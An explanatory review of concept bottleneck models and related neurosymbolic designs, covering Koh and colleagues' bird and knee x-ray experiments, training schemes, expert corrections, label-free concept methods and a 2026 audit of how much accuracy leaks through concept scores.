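# Separating perception from reasoning in neural networks, and the case for intermediate representations people can inspect

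## The argument for exposing intermediate steps, and how to test it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers set during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers usually train the whole network together, from raw input to final answer. Its answers are often accurate, but it is often hard to say why it gave a particular one. One line of research tries to fix this by splitting the network into two parts. The perception part converts the input into a description in terms people already use, such as "curved beak" or "bone spur", and the reasoning part works out the answer from that description alone. A person can read the description, check it against the original photograph or scan, and change it.

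### Weights, activations and layers

A network receives its input as a list of numbers. For a photograph, these are the brightness values of the pixels. The numbers pass through a series of steps called layers, and each layer consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. With one common choice of function, the output is

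a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The output a is the neuron's activation, and the next layer takes these activations as its input. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input.

Training compares the network's final answer with the correct one, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. Nothing in this procedure favors neurons that represent things people have names for.

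Anyone who has a copy of a neural network can print every weight and activation with a few lines of code, although textbooks call its middle layers "hidden layers". The difficulty is that these numbers have no known meaning. In 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, said that the internal state of its own models is a long list of activations without a clear meaning, because each concept is spread across many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

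Named intermediate steps help when a model is too complicated for anyone to follow, but not when its owner keeps it secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses "black box" for both kinds of model. Her example of a model that is secret but not very complicated is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could understand the model if the company published it.

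### The argument

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of a model that grades the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays, and a radiologist who disagrees with one of the grades. She might want to know whether the model detected a bone spur, or what it would predict if she told it that there was one.

1. A wrong grade can come from perception (the system missed the bone spur) or from reasoning (the system registered the bone spur and drew the wrong grade from it).
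2. In a network that does both in one computation, no activation marks the point where perception ends, so the wrong grade looks the same either way.
3. If the system has to pass through a set of named values, the radiologist can compare those values with the x-ray. Wrong values point to perception. Correct values followed by a wrong grade point to reasoning.
4. She can also overwrite a wrong value and let the rest of the system recompute the grade.

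Software engineers tend to stress the second step. In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) trace the trouble to training all the parts of a model together against a single measure of error. A change to how the model encodes its input then affects everything downstream, so engineers have to retest the whole system after a small repair. With a stable boundary between the parts, engineers could replace the perception part and leave the rest alone. The paper is a design proposal with an imaginary office assistant as its worked example, so it argues for this benefit but does not measure it.

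*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, gives a small example of the third and fourth steps. A model has to name the room in a photograph of a living room, and it assigns a score of 0.8 to "bed" although the photograph contains no bed. A user sets the score to 0.0, and the answer changes to "living room" without retraining. If the model had answered "bedroom" with every score correct, the fault would lie in how it combines the scores.

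Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that a trace of the explicit reasoning is faithful to that reasoning but does not show how the neural part arrived at its symbols. Rudin cites a network for chest x-rays that turned out to be picking up the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of x-ray machine. A perception part could also use that word to set the score for some clinical sign, and the score would look ordinary. So even if every step of the argument holds, separating perception from reasoning makes the unreadable part smaller and gives it an output that a person can check, but does not make that part readable.

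### Terms

Engineers train a monolithic network as a single piece from input to output. It has intermediate values at every layer, but nobody has assigned them a human meaning. A module is a part of a system that has its own task and connects to the other parts through an interface. The interface specifies which values pass between the parts, what range they fall in, and what they stand for. These values are the intermediate representation.

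A concept is a property that people have a name for and that designers want the model to detect. A concept score is the number the model gives for how strongly the concept is present. A symbol is a discrete item that explicit rules can operate on, such as the digit 7 or the label "red light". A score of 0.8 can carry more information than a simple "yes", which helps accuracy but makes it harder to be sure what the number represents. Many systems combine the two approaches by attaching probabilities to symbols.

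### Three designs

The simplest design puts a layer of scores for named concepts, chosen in advance by people, in the middle of an otherwise ordinary network. A concept encoder g turns the raw input x into these scores, and a label predictor f turns the scores into the answer, so the model computes f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model (CBM) is the standard version. The label predictor is usually small, often just a weighted sum, so a reader can see how much each concept adds to the answer.

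In the second design, a neurosymbolic system, the perception part produces a symbolic description, and a program or a set of logical rules operates on it. A description can hold more structure than a row of scores, such as several objects, their properties, and the relations between them. People wrote the rules, or can at least read them, so the reasoning part contains no unnamed numbers. Marra and colleagues compare the symbols in such a system with the concepts of a CBM because both form a bottleneck that a person can inspect.

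The third design is entirely neural and gives different parts of the network different jobs. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, proposes a brain-inspired network with specialist encoders for vision, sound and text, a controller that decides which of them to use, and feedback between them. Luthra claims that engineers could inspect and debug each specialist's output independently. This seems optimistic, because the specialists communicate through a shared space of learned vectors, and a learned vector is the same kind of unlabelled list that made the monolithic network hard to read. Such a design may show where a function happens without showing what passes between the functions. Schuler and colleagues add that interfaces between purely neural modules are often statistical, so swapping one module may mean realigning its neighbours. Luthra's evidence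 so far is a small proof-of-concept study of representations inside a language model, and the full system is still only a proposal.

### Where the idea came from

The first design is older than the current generation of neural networks. In 2009 two groups working on image recognition built systems around attributes, the field's term for concepts at the time. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. They took an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal, collected over 30,000 photographs of those animals, and trained their system to detect the attributes. To recognise a new animal, the system then needed only a description of its attributes. If the detectors for stripes and hooves work on other species,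 the system can identify a zebra without having been trained on pictures of zebras.

The other group worked on faces. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, had to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 separate classifiers for describable traits ("mustache", "round jaw", "smiling"), collected the scores for each photograph into a vector C(I), and gave both vectors to a final classifier D:

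v(I₁, I₂) = D(C(I₁), C(I₂))

A positive value of v means the same person. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of photographs from the internet, this method cut the error rate by about 24% relative to the best earlier method. The individual scores varied widely in quality. The classifier for colour photographs was right 95.5% of the time, but the one for wavy hair was right only 64.5% of the time. The system performed well even though some of its scores were rather unreliable, so a system's accuracy alone doesn't show that its concepts are sound.

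Monolithic networks soon overtook the attribute systems, and according to Koh and colleagues, this left the impression that using named concepts reduced accuracy. Eleven years after the attribute systems, Koh and colleagues tried to show that the reduction could be small with modern networks on both sides of the concept layer.

Neurosymbolic AI has separate roots in expert systems, collections of if-then rules that programmers wrote from the 1970s on. Each conclusion could be traced to the rules that produced it, but these systems did not learn well from raw data such as images. Neural networks do learn well from such data, but their conclusions are harder to justify. Neurosymbolic AI therefore aims to use a network to produce symbols from the data and rules to draw conclusions from those symbols.

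### Explaining a network afterwards

The main alternative is to train the monolithic network first and look for an explanation later, an approach called post-hoc interpretability. Rudin wrote the best-known case against relying on it for high-stakes decisions. Her central argument concerns explanations that take the form of a second, simpler model imitating the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original for only 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and the user does not know which people those are.

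An imitation can also match the original model's outputs while using different information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model with race as one of its inputs to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can track the scores of one that doesn't. Saliency maps have a different limitation. They highlight the parts of an image that mattered to the network, but don't show how the network used them. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same.

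She also claims that people accept all this because they wrongly believe readable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models to find and fix mistakes in the data. Three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input.

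These are strong examples, but they all start from tables whose columns already have names, which photographs lack. For images, Rudin relies mostly on networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures (this head looks like that head). She reports that they are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, but concedes that they are harder to train. These networks show which training examples a picture resembles rather than giving a list of named concepts.

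Her argument about imitation also does not apply to post-hoc methods that examine the original network's activations instead of building a substitute for it. Anthropic used dictionary learning to find millions of recurring patterns of activation, called features, in the middle layer of Claude 3.0 Sonnet. When the researchers amplified a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This kind of intervention shows that the feature has a causal role, which a good imitation cannot show. Anthropic reported other limits. The features were a small subset of what the model had learned, finding a full set would have taken more computing than the training itself, and having the features did not show how the model used them. Koh and colleagues add that a post-hoc search can find nothing if the network never learned the concept the user cares about.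 Choosing the concepts beforehand avoids this problem, but researchers must still check that the trained system has kept to them.

### Five questions

The argument is about what a named interface would make possible. Whether a particular system achieves this depends on five things, and a system can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Does everything the answer depends on pass through the exposed layer? If the reasoning part also receives the raw input, unnamed information can reach it around the concepts, by what Koh and colleagues call a side channel. The extreme case is a network that predicts the concepts on one branch and the answer on another. Its printed concepts look like reasons, and editing them changes nothing. Leakage is harder to notice. Here the scores themselves carry information beyond what their names cover, as when the exact value of "curved beak" also depends on the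 background of the photograph and the label predictor has learned to exploit this.

2. Does each entry mean what its name says? This is the matter of grounding. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It can learn to register pedestrians as red lights, and it will stop correctly every time. Then someone reuses the same symbols in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights. The usual check is to compare concept scores with human labels on fresh examples, and even that can mislead when the fresh examples share the accidental correlations of the training data.

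3. Does correcting an entry correct the answer? It should, if the first two questions have good answers and the reasoning part handles the corrected value sensibly. The correction concerns the model and not the world. Koh and colleagues take the hypothetical case of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's score for swelling can still improve the grade, because swelling predicts arthritis, and a doctor should not infer from this that treating the swelling would help the joint.

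4. What does the design cost in accuracy? Rudin denies that there has to be a cost. Knab and colleagues, reviewing the field some years later, call the trade-off persistent and say where it comes from in concept bottleneck models. The design assumes that once the concepts c are known, the input x adds nothing about the answer y, or P(y | x, c) = P(y | c). A list of concepts that satisfies this is complete. With an incomplete list, the missing information either gets lost, and accuracy falls, or leaks through the scores, and accuracy survives at the expense of the first two questions. High accuracy from a short list of concepts is therefore a reason to look for leakage as well as a reason to be pleased.

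5. Can anyone build it where nobody can list the concepts? Radiologists and birdwatchers have a vocabulary ready. It is much less clear what the list would be for judging an essay or choosing the next word of a sentence, and some critics think that the opacity lies in such tasks and not in the networks. Pretrained language models can now propose concepts and label examples, though Marra and colleagues warn that a system built this way may inherit their misunderstandings.

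Kumar and colleagues ran into this last problem in 2009. They could gather labels easily enough, collecting over 125,000 confirmed ones in a month for less than $5,000, but they suspected that many of the cues people use to recognise a face have no concise description. So they trained a second set of classifiers on resemblance to 60 reference people, such as having a mouth like one person's or a nose like another's. These cut the earlier error rate by about 26%, slightly more than the 65 named traits did. Both sets together cut it by about 32%, which suggests that the resemblances captured something the named traits had missed.

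## Identifying birds through named attributes

Birds are easier than faces to describe in words because birdwatchers already describe species by wing colour, beak shape and belly pattern. Koh and colleagues tested their concept bottleneck model on photographs of birds and on knee x-rays.

### The photographs and their labels

The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 species. For each picture, a crowdworker marked which of 312 attributes the bird had, such as a blue wing or a spotted head. The crowdworkers were not birding experts, and some would call a belly red where others would call it rufous, a reddish brown.

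Koh and colleagues dealt with this noise by majority vote. If more than half of the photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow got that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 species still had after the vote, which left 112.

The vote removes many mistakes, but it also replaces a description of each photograph with a description of the species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that in the original data, every picture has its own labels and a rating of the annotator's certainty. After the vote, a photograph of a crow with its wings out of view still has the label "black wings", and a young bird has the same labels as an adult. An encoder that reproduced these labels perfectly would sometimes output attributes the picture does not show, probably by recognising the species first.

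The knee data consist of 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. The model predicts the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the concepts are 10 graded signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Here every x-ray has its own labels. Radiologists use these signs when they assign the severity grade, so the list should be close to complete.

### From scores to an answer

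The model computes y = f(g(x)). For the birds, the concept encoder g is a large image network with 112 outputs, one per attribute. The label predictor f is a single linear layer. It computes a weighted sum of the attribute scores for each species, and the species with the highest sum is the prediction.

In an invented example with two species and three concepts, the encoder receives a photograph of a red-winged blackbird in shade and barely detects the red patch on its shoulder.

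| Concept | Score | Weight for red-winged blackbird | Weight for common grackle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black body | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Red shoulder patch | 0.2 | 4 | −3 |
| Yellow eye | 0.3 | −2 | 3 |

The total for the blackbird is 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.1. The total for the grackle is 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.2, so the model predicts "grackle". A birdwatcher who looks at the three scores can see that the patch's score of 0.2 is wrong and set it to 1. The blackbird's total then rises to 4.3, the grackle's falls to −1.2, and the prediction changes to "red-winged blackbird". The score for the yellow eye was also slightly off, but correcting the patch's score was enough to fix the prediction. The score for the black body doesn't affect which bird the model picks because it adds the same amount to both totals.

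### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires photographs with labels for both the species and the attributes. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the label, and this model has two of them:

concept loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

task loss = Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here i indexes the photographs and j indexes the attributes. The label for attribute j in photograph i is cᵢⱼ, the correct species is yᵢ, and L_C and L_Y measure the error on a single item. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of reducing these losses.

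Independent training trains the encoder and the label predictor separately and combines them only afterward. The encoder learns to match the attribute labels. The label predictor learns to name the species from the true attribute labels, so f(cᵢ) replaces f(g(xᵢ)) in the task loss. Because all photographs of a species have the same attribute labels after the vote, the label predictor sees at most 200 different rows of zeros and ones. It learns which species matches a perfect description, but its training includes no uncertain ones.

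Sequential training starts with the same encoder, freezes it, and trains the label predictor on the encoder's scores, so the predictor can learn which scores to rely on. If the encoder often mixes up red and rufous bellies, the predictor can give both scores less weight.

Joint training adjusts both parts together to reduce task loss + λ × concept loss. Mistakes about the species now change the encoder too, so a concept score can drift away from its label if that improves the species prediction. A larger λ allows less drift. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a monolithic network, and with a very large λ it behaves like the sequential version. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the birds and λ = 1 for the knees, the values that gave the most accurate answers while keeping the concept scores accurate.

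### Accuracy with and without the concept layer

The table gives the errors Koh and colleagues measured on photographs and x-rays not used in training. The knee errors are root mean square errors, which weight large misses more heavily than small ones.

| Model | Wrong species (birds) | Wrong attributes (birds) | Error in grade (knees) | Error in signs (knees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
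| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Monolithic | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The monolithic network has no concept scores, so the researchers filled in the two concept columns by training linear detectors on its activations after the network itself was trained. These detectors did clearly worse than the built-in scores, which supports choosing the concepts before training if someone already knows what they are.

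The concept layer did not hurt performance on the knee task, where the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the monolithic network, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task. Koh and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair for the joint model, whose accuracy was 2.4 percentage points below the monolithic network's. The independent model was 6.5 points below, so it made over a third more mistakes than the monolithic network. Only the joint model's scores may drift, however, so some of the accuracy it recovered could come from leakage.

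An attribute error of 3.4% means about four wrong attributes per photograph. Roughly nine in ten attribute labels are "absent", so a detector that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. A better measure here is the F1 score, which combines the share of reported attributes that are present with the share of present attributes that the model reports. It was 0.92 for the concept bottleneck models and 0.77 for the detectors added afterwards.

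The knee models also needed less data. The sequential model matched the monolithic network with about a quarter of the training set. Koh and colleagues sketch a reason for this in a much simpler setting, where every relation is linear and the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. As the training set grows, the error above the unavoidable noise obeys

excess error with concepts / excess error without ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

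where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and ten times as much noise in the answer as in the concepts, the bound is 0.1. A short list of reliably measurable concepts therefore helps most when the answer itself is noisy. The formula assumes a complete list, which is more plausible for the knees than for many other tasks.

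Named attributes also reduced errors caused by misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training, then paired the species with different scenes for the test. The monolithic network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the encoder was trained on black wings against many backgrounds and was less likely to associate them with one. The researchers do not expect every list of concepts to help.

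### Correcting the scores

To test interventions, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who always knows the true value of a concept. In the knee-grading task, they corrected the most helpful concepts first, in an order they had determined using separate data. Two corrections reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

For the birds, the researchers corrected related attributes together, since a person who says that a wing is red has also said that it isn't black. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups. They chose the groups at random, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird.

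The independent models gained the most from corrections on both tasks, because their label predictors were trained on true concept values, which are what corrections supply. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two with no knee concepts corrected, but the best of the three with all 10 corrected. Someone who expects experts to check the scores might therefore prefer a model that is less accurate without corrections.

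Even entering a correction was awkward for the other two bird models, because their label predictors use raw scores, which have no fixed maximum or minimum to represent "yes" and "no". The researchers used a value near the top of the range seen in training for "yes" and one near the bottom for "no". When they instead trained a joint model on probabilities between 0 and 1, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

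Corrections can also make a model slightly less accurate. This happened with a joint knee model trained with λ = 0.01, because its scores matched the true concepts so poorly that replacing them with correct values increased the error. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the small network that predicted labels for the knees with a linear layer. Accuracy before any corrections hardly changed, but corrections became less effective, and the researchers could not explain why. Good accuracy on both concepts and answers is therefore not enough to show that people can usefully correct a model, so the corrections themselves have to be tested.

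The bird results are probably optimistic. Koh and colleagues note that real experts make mistakes and that birds of one species do not always look alike. Their simulated expert also took its corrections from the majority-vote labels of the correct species, so each correction revealed some information about the species. If a part of the bird was out of view, they set its attributes to 0, the same value they gave to visibly absent attributes. Knab and colleagues describe this as a general problem with concept scores, since a zero can mean weak evidence, a definite "no", or that nobody can tell.

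### Concepts without hand labelling

Most tasks have no ready-made table of attributes, so a builder needs both a list of concepts and a way to detect them. Since 2023, many researchers have taken both from pretrained models. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) got the list from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They asked it for the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted phrases that were too long, too similar to each other, or too close to the name of a class, because a concept called "crow" would not explain why the model answered "crow".

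To detect the concepts, the researchers used CLIP, an image-text model trained to place a picture and a phrase that fits it close together in a shared vector space. This let them score how well each phrase fit each training picture without human labels. They then added a linear layer to an existing image network and trained the layer's outputs to correlate with CLIP's scores. They discarded any concept whose output correlated too weakly, and trained a label predictor in which each class uses only 25 to 35 concepts.

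This model reached 74.31% accuracy on the birds, compared with 76.70% for the original network. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 kinds of object, it reached 71.95% with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.13%. Oikarinen and colleagues believe it was the first concept bottleneck model at that scale. Training it took less than four hours once they had saved the outputs of the two pretrained networks.

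Relying on CLIP makes it harder to know what the scores mean. In the x-ray study, researchers could compare each score with a radiologist's reading. Here, the "spotted head" score is trained to match CLIP's output, and the concept is kept if the two agree. If CLIP responds to something else in the picture, the score will too, and the concept will still pass the test.

Other researchers find patterns first and name them afterward. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) splits CLIP's image vectors into recurring patterns and gives each pattern the name whose CLIP vector is closest to it. Its models were almost always more accurate than earlier ones whose concepts had been chosen for the task. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) converted more than 40 existing image classifiers into concept bottleneck models without using CLIP or concept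 labels.

### Replacing each score with a vector

When the list of concepts is incomplete, one remedy is to add a side channel of unnamed units next to the concept scores. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found that models with these units were accurate, but correcting their concepts had little effect on their answers. They proposed representing each concept with a vector instead of a single score.

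In their design, the encoder produces two vectors for every concept, cᵢ⁺ for when the concept is present and cᵢ⁻ for when it is absent, along with a probability pᵢ that it is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

cᵢ = pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻

If the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 but an expert sees white wings, the expert sets the probability to 1, and the label predictor receives only cᵢ⁺. To prepare the predictor for this, the researchers randomly corrected each concept with 25% probability during training.

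The benefit was largest when there were few concepts. On a set of celebrity faces with 256 classes and only 6 concepts, the model was about 5% more accurate than a network without concepts, and corrections improved its accuracy further. It also tolerated a few wrong corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector for the wrong state still carries information about the answer.

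The drawback is that a person reads only the probability, while the label predictor reads the whole vector, which can hold much more than whether the wings are white. The researchers found that "white wings" vectors for the same type of bird lay close together, both among birds with white wings and among those without. They present this as a sign of rich meaning, but it also fits the definition of leakage, since the vectors carry information about the type of bird, which the name "white wings" does not cover.

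### The field in 2026

Knab and colleagues' survey, published in May 2026, includes 2 papers on concept bottleneck models from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images, and nearly all the models sort inputs into classes. Linear label predictors are by far the most common. None of the three training methods has become standard. Joint and sequential training are both widespread. Independent training suits interventions best, but it needs concept labels that many newer models don't have.

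The accuracy lost by adding a concept layer depends heavily on the image network underneath it. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compared concept models with ordinary linear classifiers that used the same image features. They narrowed the accuracy gap by training the label predictor partly to imitate the ordinary classifier. With an older image network, ResNet-50, the concept model still scored lower on a 100-class version of ImageNet, at 85.47% compared with 91.30% for the ordinary classifier. On Places365, a collection of scenes, it scored 35.44% compared with 47.33%. With the strongest image network they tried, and a different image-text model supplying the concept scores, the concept model scored 96.14% on the 100 ImageNet classes and the ordinary classifier scored 96.56%.

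However, a small gap is not necessarily a good sign. In many recent designs, including that of Oikarinen and colleagues, the concept scores are weighted sums of image features and the answer is a weighted sum of concept scores, so the answer is just a weighted sum of the image features. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in a model of this kind with random strings such as "yeoxs", and it still scored over 85% on the 100 classes. After they added a nonlinear step to the concept encoder, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The original bird model doesn't have this flaw because its encoder is a full nonlinear network trained on the attribute labels.

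The reported gap on bird images has closed. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, reached 89.13% on CUB, against 85.48% for a linear classifier on the same version of CLIP. The comparison somewhat favours their model because it learns where in the picture to look for each concept, while the linear classifier uses CLIP's features unchanged. But their model also averaged 90.00% across their datasets, against 87.14% for a classifier with a fine-tuned image encoder.

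Zhong and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that can read images, to check whether the highest-scoring concepts fitted each photograph. It rated 72.49% of them relevant for the bird photographs. When the researchers removed the part of the training that pushes the scores of a species' own concepts above the rest, accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.13% to 88.47%, but the share of concepts rated relevant fell to 37.61%.

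## How much of the bird models' accuracy passes through the attributes

Koh and colleagues' joint model identified the right species in about 80% of the bird photographs. If that accuracy came from the attributes visible in each photograph, someone given a list of those attributes should do roughly as well. Saralajew and colleagues tried this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026) and reached only 37.5% accuracy.

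They used the original annotations for the same 112 attributes, in which a single crowdworker had judged each photograph. They trained three kinds of classifier to name the species from those yes-or-no answers alone: a linear model, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. The neural network did best, at 37.5%, where guessing would give 0.5%. The bottleneck models they trained on the photographs did far better. With Koh and colleagues' species-level labels, a joint concept bottleneck model reached 72.6%, and a concept embedding model, which replaces each score with a vector, reached 76.9%.

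Saralajew and colleagues call the 37.5% a reference, not a ceiling. Crowdworkers made mistakes, and some marked body and tail attributes in a photograph that shows only the bird's head. A "yes" label also omits shades and proportions that an image network can legitimately pick up. A model that scores well above the reference is getting information from somewhere other than the annotated attributes, but its score alone doesn't show whether that is a problem.

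The same test is easy with the majority-vote labels because each species has a different set of them. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) gave a linear classifier the true species-level attribute labels, and it classified every bird correctly.

The species labels and the crowdworkers' labels agree on about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers that crowdworkers were sure of raises this to just 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the crowdworker saw an attribute that the species label marks as absent, as can happen when males and females have different plumage. In the rest, the species label marks an attribute as present but the crowdworker did not see it.

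Koh and colleagues' encoders matched the species-level labels 96.6% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that an encoder can get well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it. This is a little too strong, because some of the disagreements with the species-level labels are crowdworkers' mistakes, and an encoder that avoided those mistakes would match the labels. But other disagreements concern parts that are out of view, like the crow's hidden wings.

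### How a score can carry more than its name

The usual definition of leakage relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A)

Here H(B) is the uncertainty about B in bits, and H(B | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. Let Cᵢ be the true value of attribute i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the species. The score leaks information about the species if

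I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls this task leakage and distinguishes it from leakage between concepts, where the score for one attribute carries more information about another attribute than the first attribute's true value does.

Two scores are enough to show how this works. Suppose a model has to tell apart four equally common species, all with black wings and none with a red belly, and it produces these invented scores:

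| Species | Score for "black wings" | Score for "red belly" |
|---|---|---|
| American crow | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Fish crow | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Common raven | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| White-necked raven | 0.99 | 0.09 |

The true attributes are the same for all four birds, so only the scores distinguish them. Identifying one of four equally likely species takes 2 bits of information. The "black wings" score provides 1 bit by separating crows from ravens, and the "red belly" score provides the other. A linear label predictor with large enough weights can therefore name all four species correctly.

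Someone reading the scores would see no errors, since each one is correct when rounded. Crows do have black wings, but correcting a crow's "black wings" score from 0.91 to 1 changes the answer from crow to raven, because the label predictor has learned to associate high values with ravens.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would destroy this code, and researchers have often proposed it as a fix for leakage. Saralajew and colleagues tested how much leakage rounding removes. They froze their trained models and fitted new linear classifiers to the scores alone, to the rounded scores, and, for the concept embedding model, to the full vectors. The table gives species accuracy in percent.

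| Model and training labels | Model's own answer | From its scores | From rounded scores | From its vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |
| Embedding, per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| Bottleneck, species-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Embedding, species-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |

The embedding model trained on per-image labels loses 15 points of accuracy when a classifier has only its displayed scores, and a classifier with the full vectors recovers those points. Rounding the scores lowers accuracy by another 13 points, to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% reference. More than two fifths of this model's accuracy therefore depends on information that a person checking a list of attributes would not see.

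The ordinary bottleneck model has a much smaller gap between its own answers and those recovered from its scores. Its label predictor receives only these scores, and Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because they trained the new classifier differently from the original predictor.

With species-level labels, rounding the scores to yes or no lowers accuracy by less than a point, because the pattern of yeses and noes already identifies the species. This also exposes a weakness in the formal definition of leakage, which treats the labels as the truth and so misses species information that the labels themselves brought in. Together, the true species-level labels remove all uncertainty about the species, about 7.6 bits for 200 species, and no set of scores can remove more than that. So when the whole set of scores is compared with those labels, it cannot count as leaking,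 even if the "white belly" detector responds only to the bird's head.

### Four routes into the scores

If the label predictor receives only the scores, any information it uses about the species must be in those scores. Saralajew and colleagues identify four design choices that allow the scores to contain this information.

A standard image network computes every score from all or most of the photograph, so its "orange beak" detector can respond to the wings, the pose or the background.

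The detectors usually all use the same image features. Training then favours features that help detect many attributes at once, and the scores for several attributes tend to rise together even if only some of them are present.

Scores can also depend on the length of the feature vector. A typical score for attribute i is

sᵢ = wᵢ · g(x) = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖g(x)‖ cos θᵢ

where g(x) is the vector of image features, wᵢ is the attribute's weight vector, and θᵢ is the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the features match the attribute, but a longer g(x) pushes many scores towards their extremes at once. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed the lengths of both vectors in one model, its attribute accuracy barely moved, from 82.8% to 81.6%, while its species accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%. They conclude that length carries information about the species.

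Joint training is the fourth route, since errors in naming the species then change the attribute detectors.

To compare these choices, the researchers built a family of models that scored attributes in the same way. Each compared the features at every location in the photograph with a learned vector for the attribute, using only the angle between them, and took the best match as the score. A linear classifier fitted to the frozen scores then named the species. One version used ResNet-50, an ordinary image network that takes in the whole picture. The others used BagNets, in which each feature depends on a small square patch of the 224-by-224-pixel image.

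| Area behind each feature | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised its species accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% but cut the accuracy of the attributes meant to explain its answers from 90.4% to 70.6%.

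The other two routes look less important here. Making all the detectors share one set of features lowered species accuracy in both networks. The whole-image model reached 72.1% even though every model in the comparison ignored vector length, so scores can carry a great deal of information about the species without it.

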